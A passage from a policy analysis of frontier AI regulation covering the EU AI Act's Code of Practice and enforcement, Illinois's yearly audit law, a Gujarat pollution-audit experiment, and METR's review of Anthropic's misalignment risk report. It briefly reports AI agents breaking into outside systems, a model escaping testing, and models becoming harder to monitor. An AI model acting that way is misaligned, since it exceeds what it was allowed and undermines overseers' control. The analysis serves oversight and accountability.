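A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the act's preamble, companies should know before training ends that they will meet the threshold, because they have to plan such large training runs in advance.

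The company in the earlier example plans a model in January, trains it from March to August and releases it the following January. If training uses 9.6 × 10^25 operations at a steady pace, it passes 10^25 after about 19 of the 184 days. But the company has known since January that it would pass that mark, so its notice is due by about early February, almost a year before the release and roughly when officials would have heard under Biden's order.

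The company can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the company must base this argument on the model's capabilities. The clearest example would be a model that turned out mediocre despite a long training run. If the Commission rejects the argument, the strict rules apply. The company therefore bears the burden of proof, as Bengio, Hinton, Yao and their co-authors wanted, but only on whether its model belongs in the systemic-risk category.

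The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders can learn more from such a list than from New York's list of companies, because they can check whether each model on it has a public safety report.

### What the act requires

The act requires companies to evaluate these models with standardized, up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure each model and the equipment it runs on.

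The duty to reduce risk goes further than SB 53, because a company could follow its own plan exactly and still break the law if the plan left too much risk. But the act does not define how much risk is too much.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

Most of the detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security deals with systemic risk. Bengio led one of the working groups, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, was vice-chair of another.

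A company that signs the Code first writes a framework, which it must finish within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. In the example, the framework would be due around the start of training. The company defines risk tiers, mostly by what the model can do, and explains which risks it would accept and which protections it would add at each tier. It also estimates when its models will reach the next tier. The AI Office gets the framework without redactions, and the company reviews it at least once a year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template that any company may copy, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025).

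Next, the company assesses the model for four named risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks. For each one, it gathers evidence, tests the model, works out how the harm might happen, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. Manipulation is the main risk the EU covers that California's list of catastrophic risks does not.

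The company then compares the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced that risk, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale. The company still sets its own limits, but signatories have agreed to define their tiers in measurable terms, so a promise to test "as appropriate" is harder to defend in the EU than in California.

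The company must send the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. If it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report by then, it may have up to 15 more business days to send the full report. The report describes the model, the tests and the protections, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also describe foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This is close to the falsifiable safety case that Bengio and his co-authors proposed in 2024. For example, a company might argue that its model is safe because it fails at long hacking tasks, and accept that better tools could invalidate the argument.

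### When outsiders must test the model

The Code also requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the two exceptions: the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or the company cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Together, these amount to much of the white-box access in the 2024 proposals. However, Bengio and his co-authors wanted auditors inside the company from the start of development, whereas most of the evaluators' work under the Code can wait until shortly before release. The evaluators also test the model rather than the company, and they do not have to issue a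 formal finding on whether the company followed its framework, so this is not a third-party audit.

The exception for similarly safe models is reasonable for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. A company could hardly use it for a new model that outperforms all its predecessors, because higher scores on capability tests weaken the claim that the model is similarly safe. The exception for a shortage of evaluators is more worrying. Few organizations can test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, and they are most likely to be overbooked when several companies release powerful models at once. The company has to justify using an exception in its model report, but the model may already be on sale by then.

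The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reported that an early, simpler draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and suggested the AI Office as one of the testers.

### Who signed, and what it changes

The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, includes Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, calling the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. No Chinese developer was on the original list.

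A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways. Meta therefore has the same legal duties as OpenAI but must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. The Commission has said that it will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code, while companies that have not signed can expect more questions. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine.

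A company that signs the Code can still violate the act, and breaching the Code does not automatically break the law. But a company that promised outside testing and skipped it would find it hard to argue that the act required less.

### The Commission's powers

Companies had a year to prepare before the Commission could enforce these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, impose fines and order companies to correct problems, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. In serious cases, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or order a recall.

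The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Commission can also fine a company for refusing an information request, even if nobody can prove that its model is dangerous.

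### What the Commission has done so far

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about the duties that apply only to them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. The questions covered how the companies protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release.

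The Commission's language became harsher in September, after more reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins that summer because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It sent a second set of questions in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

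Both companies had answered by 25 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both, which could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was still studying the replies. The Commission had not found either company in breach or fined either one.

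Some European politicians consider this too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, as saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. But the Commission had held its powers for only four months, and a hasty decision that a court overturned would weaken its position. A fairer criticism would be that the Commission didn't know enough beforehand. It has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, so even a signatory of the Code may omit information that officials then have to discover for themselves.

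### Models still in testing

The investigations may depend on whether the act covers models that a company is still testing. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for these purposes. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act clearly does not apply to such activities. An unnamed Commission official replied that the rules apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). On this view, the rules apply to the break-in at Hugging Face because the company has European customers.

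The Commission officially holds that companies must manage systemic risk from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. A company with no duties before release could hardly carry out the early notification and risk assessments that the act requires. But the act regulates products, and a research model that nobody intends to sell is not obviously a product. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus.

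If a model escapes, the Commission has a stronger case against a company that was testing it for release in Europe than against one that intended it only for research, even if the damage is the same. The company planning a release should already have been assessing the model's risks, and an escape suggests that it did so badly. The preamble excludes a model used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's chatbot may not qualify for this exclusion, but no court has decided how far it extends.

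If Scannell's interpretation prevails, EU law will have the same gap as most other laws, although its notification duty begins much earlier. A company could notify the Commission of a model in February, and the Commission could be unable to act on what happened during testing in July. An amendment covering large internal models would be clearer than making coverage depend on whether a victim has European customers.

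### Telling the regulator or telling the public

Signatories to the EU's Code send their full frameworks to the AI Office, whereas California makes large developers publish theirs. Signatories publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and only in as much detail as that requires. They may remove sensitive commercial information.

Regulators can require more detail when reports are confidential. For example, a developer may say publicly only that a model failed to break into a test network, but it can tell regulators that the model had fifty attempts, which tools it used and which safeguard it nearly got past, without helping criminals or competitors.

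The drawback, as with New York's confidential reports, is that fewer people can find mistakes. The Midas Project could not have accused OpenAI of violating a framework that only the AI Office had read. When journalists asked in November how many incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had reported, Regnier declined to say. Publishing the number would have revealed no trade secrets and helped outsiders judge whether the companies' public accounts were complete.

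Much therefore depends on the AI Office's staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one for each company that received questions in August, and some of those companies employ far more people to test their own models. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Waiting until 2030 may be too late because the models are improving quickly.

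The office can also get information from its lead scientific adviser and from the separate channels it has opened for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes the whistleblower tool as a confidential route for people who work with AI developers. The office could learn more from one engineer's message about a missing test than from weeks of reading model reports. It could also ask for shorter public versions of the reports that include the number of attempts, the main results and whether outsiders took part. Other researchers could then do some of the checking, with little extra work for the companies.

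### Too heavy, too vague or too weak

In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to delay parts of the act for two years because the rules were unclear and overlapping. Google signed the Code that month but warned that slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. A mid-sized European developer that crosses the threshold faces a real burden, because it must write a framework, hire or train evaluators and find outsiders to repeat some of their work. Still, it will already have spent tens of millions of euros on training, and if its model is well behind the frontier, the exception for similarly safe models removes some of the required testing.

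The objection about vagueness is stronger. The act and the Code rely on words such as "adequate" and "acceptable", and a company may learn what they mean only when the Commission threatens a fine. But a stricter definition would soon be out of date, and companies have also objected to detail. Meta rejected the Code, which makes a brief law more specific, partly because it added too much. The Commission could help by publishing examples of frameworks and tests it considers good enough, with the sensitive parts removed, as it works through the first reports.

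Critics outside the industry think the rules rely too much on companies' honesty. In a November letter to EU leaders, civil society groups including Pour Demain and researchers including Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 proposals, complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary, they want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about test results and how much computation they used. Otherwise, a company could avoid notifying the Commission by understating its computation.

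The same weakness affects external evaluation, since a company usually chooses its evaluators and can go without them if it finds none. Defenders of the Code can reply that a stricter rule would have delayed releases because there were too few qualified testers, or encouraged companies to hire unqualified ones. That was a good argument in 2025, but it weakens each year that the EU does little to increase the supply of qualified testers. The Commission can already appoint its own experts to evaluate individual models and demand access for them. Doing so for a few of the most capable models each year would give it results that the developers had not commissioned and show whether the companies' own reports can be trusted.

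## Illinois's requirement of yearly independent audits

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the first American state law to make frontier developers hire an independent auditor. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety plan, but doesn't have to test the model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, outside evaluators do test a company's model, but they don't have to judge whether the company kept its promises.

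Most of the rest of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes from California and New York. It has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, puts most duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, and requires a frontier AI framework, transparency reports and summaries of risk from internal use. It also copies New York's register of large developers, but developers must renew their entries every year instead of every two. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028, and a company that becomes large enough after that has 90 days to hire an auditor.

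The bill passed with broad bipartisan support, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed it, according to the Daily Herald. Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic already published safety plans, so a yearly check on whether they follow those plans may be a smaller change for them than it sounds.

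### Who hires the auditor and who sees the report

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on what the auditor finds. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and show that it is competent, which includes having employed or contracted people who understand frontier model safety.

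The act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer surely counts, but a large consulting contract may not, even though it could give an auditor more reason to please the developer than a few shares would. The ban covers the auditing firm but doesn't explicitly cover its staff. The firm has to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest in the report, which suggests that a former employee of the developer who still owns shares in it could work on the audit.

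The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't mention access to the model itself. An auditor could argue that it needs to rerun a test to confirm the result, but the developer could reply that the test logs are enough. The act guarantees much less than the white-box and fine-tuning access that Bengio, Hinton, Yao and their co-authors proposed.

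In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends ways to improve compliance. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for the safety plan have the power to carry it out. The auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

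The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, and send the copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may first redact the copy under the same rules as in California. If officials ask to see the report itself, the developer may still redact it. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some. It would be better to give officials a clear right to unredacted reports. The EU's AI Office, for example, gets companies' frameworks without redactions.

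For a developer that fails to get the audit, the maximum penalty is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each repeat. The same limits apply if it ignores its framework or makes misleading statements. Only the Attorney General can sue. A critical audit report carries no penalty of its own, but it would give the Attorney General much of the evidence for a lawsuit. The act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, although general laws against fraud would apply.

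The act also gives the auditor's staff some protection if they report a problem that their firm would rather leave out. It amends Illinois's general whistleblower law so that no employer may retaliate against an employee who discloses a violation of the act in good faith. As worded, this covers people at the auditing firm as well as engineers outside the developer's safety team.

The act requires developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public may have to wait some time for the first report. The first auditors will also have little history to examine under Illinois law, because the duty to follow a framework starts on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor. But most of the companies will have spent two years under California's version of the framework duty by then, so they should have plenty of records.

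### Compliance audits and safety audits

Under the Illinois act, the auditor examines compliance with one section, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on misleading statements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this a "compliance audit", which is more accurate than the broader descriptions from two other law firms. The headline of DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to "third-party audits of AI models", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations".

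The auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported its incidents, because the rules on incident reporting are in a section the audit doesn't cover. This omission is odd because the act sets a stricter standard for federal law. Developers can comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if the state approves it and it requires audits of incident reporting as well as of risk assessments.

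Illinois requires a compliance audit, which checks whether a company did what it was required to do. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this audit "relatively modest" because it does not assess whether the model's risk is acceptably low. A safety audit would require a way to measure the risk and an agreed limit, and *Show Your Work* notes that safety benchmarks remain contested.

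Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have each new model make 50 attempts to break into a test network. It also promises that if more than five attempts succeed, it will treat the model as dangerous and add safeguards before release. The staff give the model basic tools and ten minutes per attempt, and it succeeds twice. Senior managers review the result, and the company publishes an accurate summary and releases the model without the extra safeguards.

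A compliance auditor would find 50 attempts in the logs, two successes, the managers' signatures and a correct public summary, and would pass the developer. A safety auditor would want to know what the model could do for a serious attacker, so it might give the model publicly available hacking software and allow eight hours per attempt. If the model then succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts, its 40% success rate would be four times the developer's own limit of 10%. The developer would still have followed its framework, which didn't mention tools or time.

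The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body, writes that outsiders who test a model with different methods can show whether a company's safety conclusions hold up. Illinois doesn't require anyone to do such testing.

Conversely, a developer that promised 300 attempts and stopped at 280 deviated from its framework, though it knows much more about its model than the company that ran 50. The words "substantially" and "material" give an auditor room to treat this as a minor lapse, but they would also let a friendly auditor overlook a more serious one.

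The ban on misleading statements could bring some safety questions into the audit. If the developer in the example had told the public that its model did not help hackers, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have to consider whether that was materially false. To do so, the auditor would almost certainly have to ask about the tools and the time limit. However, Illinois copied California's good-faith exemption, so a cautious auditor would probably accept a claim based on an ordinary industry test.

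Even a narrow audit could reveal problems that are hard to detect from outside. An auditor might find that a company ran twelve tests but described only the nine with reassuring results, or that it used a model internally for months without assessing it as its framework required. Identifying these problems doesn't require agreement about how to measure catastrophic risk.

The audits will be much less useful if the frameworks are vague. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes promises that a company "may also solicit external expert input", which no company can break. California's law already gave companies a reason to write this way, and a yearly audit strengthens it, because an auditor can catch a company breaking a specific promise. One remedy would be for the auditor to list the commitments that were too vague to check. Illinois doesn't require this, but an auditor could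 include the list in the report's section on methods, which would embarrass companies that had promised little.

Auditors could also judge the quality of a company's work without declaring its models safe. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rubric that grades the process behind an AI system and the quality of the outcome, based partly on interviews with the people responsible. An auditor using a similar rubric could report that the developer ran all 50 attempts but that the test was poor because of the ten-minute limit and basic tools.

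### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An auditor who depends on the audited company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Most evidence about this problem comes from scandals, which don't show how auditors behave in ordinary years or what would make them more honest. The best evidence is from factories in Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with the state's pollution board (*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, 2013).

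Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the board. The formal safeguards were strong. The board recertified audit teams every two years, and team members needed degrees in relevant subjects. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could close a plant that broke the rules and could decertify an auditor who submitted inaccurate reports.

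Everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $510 at the time), but a thorough audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't profit from accurate reports. This resembles Akerlof's market for lemons, where sellers of good used cars leave because they can't get a fair price.

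The experiment took place in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. For the 233 plants, they changed three things:

- **Selection.** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, drawing on volunteers whom the board had already certified.
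- **Pay.** A central fund paid the auditors. In the first year, everyone got 45,000 rupees per plant. In the second, the most accurate third got 52,500, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate 35,000.
- **Checking.** Outside experts, mostly from engineering colleges, repeated the measurements after a random 20% of visits, typically about six days later. The auditors knew that this might happen.

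The repeat measurements also let the researchers check how truthful the reports were. For airborne particles, auditors hired by the plants reported 73% of readings just under the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Only 19% of the experts' readings fell in that range, and their readings were generally much higher. Under the new system, the figures were 39% for auditors and 14% for experts, so the gap fell from 54 percentage points to 25.

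J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* quotes Nicholas Ryan, one of the researchers, as saying that auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to submit a false reading. IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* calls the new reports "statistically equal to the truth". That overstates the accuracy of the readings for airborne particles, but the improvement was large for every pollutant the researchers measured.

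When the researchers surveyed pollution at both groups about six months after the last audit visit, they also found lower concentrations at plants under the new system. They were running another experiment at the same time, in which the board roughly doubled its own inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two a year to four. In preliminary results, inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but the plants' pollution didn't fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think the threat of punishment was still too remote.

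The experiment can't show which change had the most effect, because the researchers changed selection, pay and checking together. The new system also paid better, and some auditors may have reported more accurately because they could afford to take the measurements. In both groups, about three in ten plants didn't submit an audit at all, often without punishment. The results still convinced the state, and the board issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

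### What Illinois has and lacks

| | Gujarat's old system | The system tested in Gujarat | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| How pay depends on the report | No effective limit | Flat, then higher for accuracy | Pay can't depend on the findings |
| Who certifies auditors | The pollution board | The pollution board | Nobody |
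| Limit on repeat work | Three years in a row | A new draw each year | None |
| Who rechecks the work | Hardly anyone | Outside experts, after 20% of visits | Nobody |
| Who sees the report | The plant and the board | The plant and the board | The public and the state, with redactions |

Illinois's safeguards are weaker on several of these points than those of the system that failed in Gujarat. Illinois doesn't certify auditors or limit how long one may keep the same client. Its main advantage is publicity. Gujarat's auditors wrote for a regulator that barely read their reports, while many journalists, researchers and competitors will read the first audit of OpenAI or Google. An audit firm that cleared a developer shortly before a scandal could lose clients in its other lines of business.

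The ban on tying an auditor's pay to the audit's results is useful but doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year and a satisfied developer would keep the same firm for ten years. An auditor that loses the client by reporting a serious violation in the first year gives up $18 million in fees. If it leaves the violation out, it loses nothing unless someone finds out. The auditor would also have few other clients to turn to, since probably no more than about a dozen companies will meet the act's definition of a large frontier developer.

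A developer could also dismiss an auditor before the report is finished. The duty to publish begins only when the developer receives the report, and the act doesn't require it to disclose an earlier change of auditors. This would create the same bias as when sellers shop among certifiers. A simple fix would be for Illinois to require both the developer and the departing auditor to tell the state why the work stopped.

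Smaller assessors are the most at risk of depending financially on the companies they evaluate. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes many of them as vulnerable in this way. Other sources of income reduce the risk. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence. Such a group is freer to be blunt, though developers may be less keen to hire it.

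The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies no longer select their own. Illinois already has part of what it would need to do this, because from 2027 its emergency management agency will charge each large developer its share of the cost of running the act. With an amendment, the agency could collect audit fees in the same way, use them to pay the auditors, and assign the auditors to developers. This would be close to the system that worked in Gujarat and would cost taxpayers nothing.

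### Where the comparison with pollution breaks down

According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, the law in Gujarat set a limit for each pollutant, and the auditors and outside experts used the same technology and standard procedures. If an auditor reported a reading just under the limit and an expert found twice as much six days later, the auditor had probably made the number up. The researchers could therefore pay auditors for accuracy.

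AI has no such limit or measuring instrument. In the example above, one tester measured a 4% success rate and the other 40%. Both were honest, but they had given the model different tools and different amounts of time, and no rule established which result was correct. A state that paid AI auditors for accuracy would need to know the accurate answer, and it doesn't. For the worst risks, even a perfect test of hacking skill would not show how likely anyone is to use the model for a serious attack.

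The lack of a risk limit also worries the companies. NetChoice, a tech industry group, asked whether a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable under a similar bill. It objected that companies would have to make release decisions under rules that didn't exist. This is a strong objection to penalizing companies after a safety audit, but a weak one to Illinois's audit, because the company writes most of the criteria itself.

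For this reason, Gujarat's lessons apply better to compliance audits than to safety audits. Whether a company ran 50 attempts is a matter of fact, like the amount of dust in a chimney, and a second auditor could check the same logs a week later. Illinois could have outside experts repeat a random fifth of each auditor's checks and publish how often their results differed from the auditor's. The experts would need the same access as the auditor, because the developer's security rules would keep the auditor from copying documents to show them.

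Gujarat's plants also cleaned up because they expected the board to act on an accurate report. The board could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and it sometimes imposed costly fines. Illinois's fines are a weak threat to companies this large. If the audits change developers' behavior, it will probably be because customers, insurers and journalists read them.

### Who will do the audits

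Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (also published in The Korea Times, 2026), complain that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". They point out that the act does not require auditors to be licensed or certified. No board admits auditors to the profession or disciplines those who do poor work.

Standards for AI audits are missing too. "Generally accepted auditing standards" is an accounting term for rules on planning an audit, gathering evidence and staying independent. These rules would help an auditor check whether managers signed off on a release, but they don't cover how to judge the quality of a test of an AI model. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, existing efforts to assess AI are fragmented and largely ad hoc, and proponents hope that making the field a profession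 would help.

Two kinds of organization could do these audits. The large accounting firms know how to run an audit and have the staff, but they would need to hire people who understand frontier models. The act seems to allow this, since an auditor can show competence partly through experience with contractors. Specialist groups such as METR understand the models but are small, and some might not want to spend their time checking signatures. Partnerships between the two seem likely, but they would work only if the specialists could refuse to sign off on a report they disagreed with.

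Most of the people with the right skills work for the companies that need auditing, and many who have left still own shares in them. A strict rule barring shareholders from auditing would make auditors more independent but harder to find. Because only a few companies need auditing each year, Illinois could probably adopt a strict rule and still find enough auditors. Even if each of a dozen audits needed ten specialists, and no specialist worked on two, the state would need 120 people.

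Other states and groups are working on standards. Illinois developers could choose auditors from the register that California is setting up, but are not required to. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote California's certification law, has urged countries and AI companies to set up standards committees.

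In discussing an agreement between the White House and AI companies, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who checks the auditors. It's a good question, although her firm sells accredited assessments of AI, which gives her a commercial interest in the answer. Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies after several auditors had missed enormous frauds. Illinois has no equivalent board for AI auditors, and its emergency management agency doesn't have to review the audits it receives.

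### False assurance and the case for starting now

A bad audit can be worse than none if people trust it. Suppose 30% of developers have seriously broken their own frameworks, and auditors clear every developer that hasn't. If they also clear 80% of the violators, 94% of all developers get a clean report, and about 26% of those are violators (0.24 ÷ 0.94). A clean report then lowers the chance that a developer is a violator only from 30% to about 26%. If the auditors clear only 20% of violators, that chance falls to about 8%. Readers of a clean report can't tell which kind of auditor wrote it, and many will assume the better kind.

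They may also misunderstand what the auditor examined. A hospital choosing an AI system could easily take "passed an independent audit under Illinois's AI safety law" to mean that the model is safe. The developer with the weak hacking test would be allowed to advertise its clean report, as long as it described the audit accurately.

In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026), of the Center for Democracy and Technology, warn that assessors may overlook the most important ways a system could cause harm, or neglect the harms that affect people most. Outside assessment may also protect AI companies more than the public. They cite New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which required audits but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

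Illinois's audit requirement is open to three criticisms. The developer's own framework determines which risks and tests the auditor examines. The state's definition of catastrophic risk excludes discrimination and most other everyday harms, although this was deliberate and other laws cover some of them. A company being sued could also use a clean audit report in its defense, although Illinois, unlike California in its certification law, doesn't explicitly give audits that role.

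The Center for Democracy and Technology lists eight factors that effective assessment requires, and its companion explainer adds that experts agree little about which risks are most important or how they might arise. *Independent Evaluations*, an older report by the US federal agency NTIA, discusses what auditors can do in the meantime. One commenter suggested keeping AI audits as close as possible to yes-or-no questions, since auditors might be liable for false assurance. NTIA thought it important that auditors disclose their scope and methods, particularly when they weigh many factors. Illinois follows both pieces of advice fairly well. Its central question is close to yes or no, and the report must describe the audit's methods, although the developer may redact that part.

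Supporters of early audits doubt that an auditing profession will develop until audits are required, so they think a state that waits for qualified auditors could wait a very long time. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supporting a proposed federal audit rule argues that mandatory verification would attract engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers to the field. Most expertise in frontier safety is now inside the AI companies, and insurers have no trusted outside source for judging catastrophic risks.

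State Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, compared it at the signing to the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel. History partly supports the comparison, since safety standards for cars and aircraft improved over decades as investigators learned from accidents. But car crashes were frequent and individually small, which allowed time to learn from them, while a single AI catastrophe could be too large to allow that.

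Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for going further, with rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. They don't think companies' own checks and public reports are enough. Several of their co-authors evaluate models for a living and would gain work from such a rule.

The case for starting now is stronger for compliance audits than for safety audits. Auditors already know how to check whether a company did what it promised, and 18 months was a reasonable time to prepare for that. Requiring them in 2028 to certify that a model is safe would be premature, because they would have to invent the criteria while the companies were paying them. But if the first auditors interpret their task narrowly, their reports will become the "best practices" that later auditors are required to follow under the act, and audits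 could remain lenient for years.

Illinois can correct some of this without a new law. Auditors have to list their methods, so officials could publish a comparison showing which auditors examined raw test logs and which relied on interviews with managers. From January 2029, the emergency management agency must report to the legislature every year and may recommend changes to the act. By then it should have at least a few audits to learn from, and it could ask outside experts to repeat one.

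## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Illinois won't require audits until 2028, but some developers already invite outsiders to examine their safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk of a catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July. One part covers misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people who build or run it. Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment was low.

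On 20 October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also read non-public examples that made Anthropic's monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence did.

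### The terms

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. METR changed some wording and improved some of its methodology after Anthropic commented on a draft, but didn't change its conclusions.

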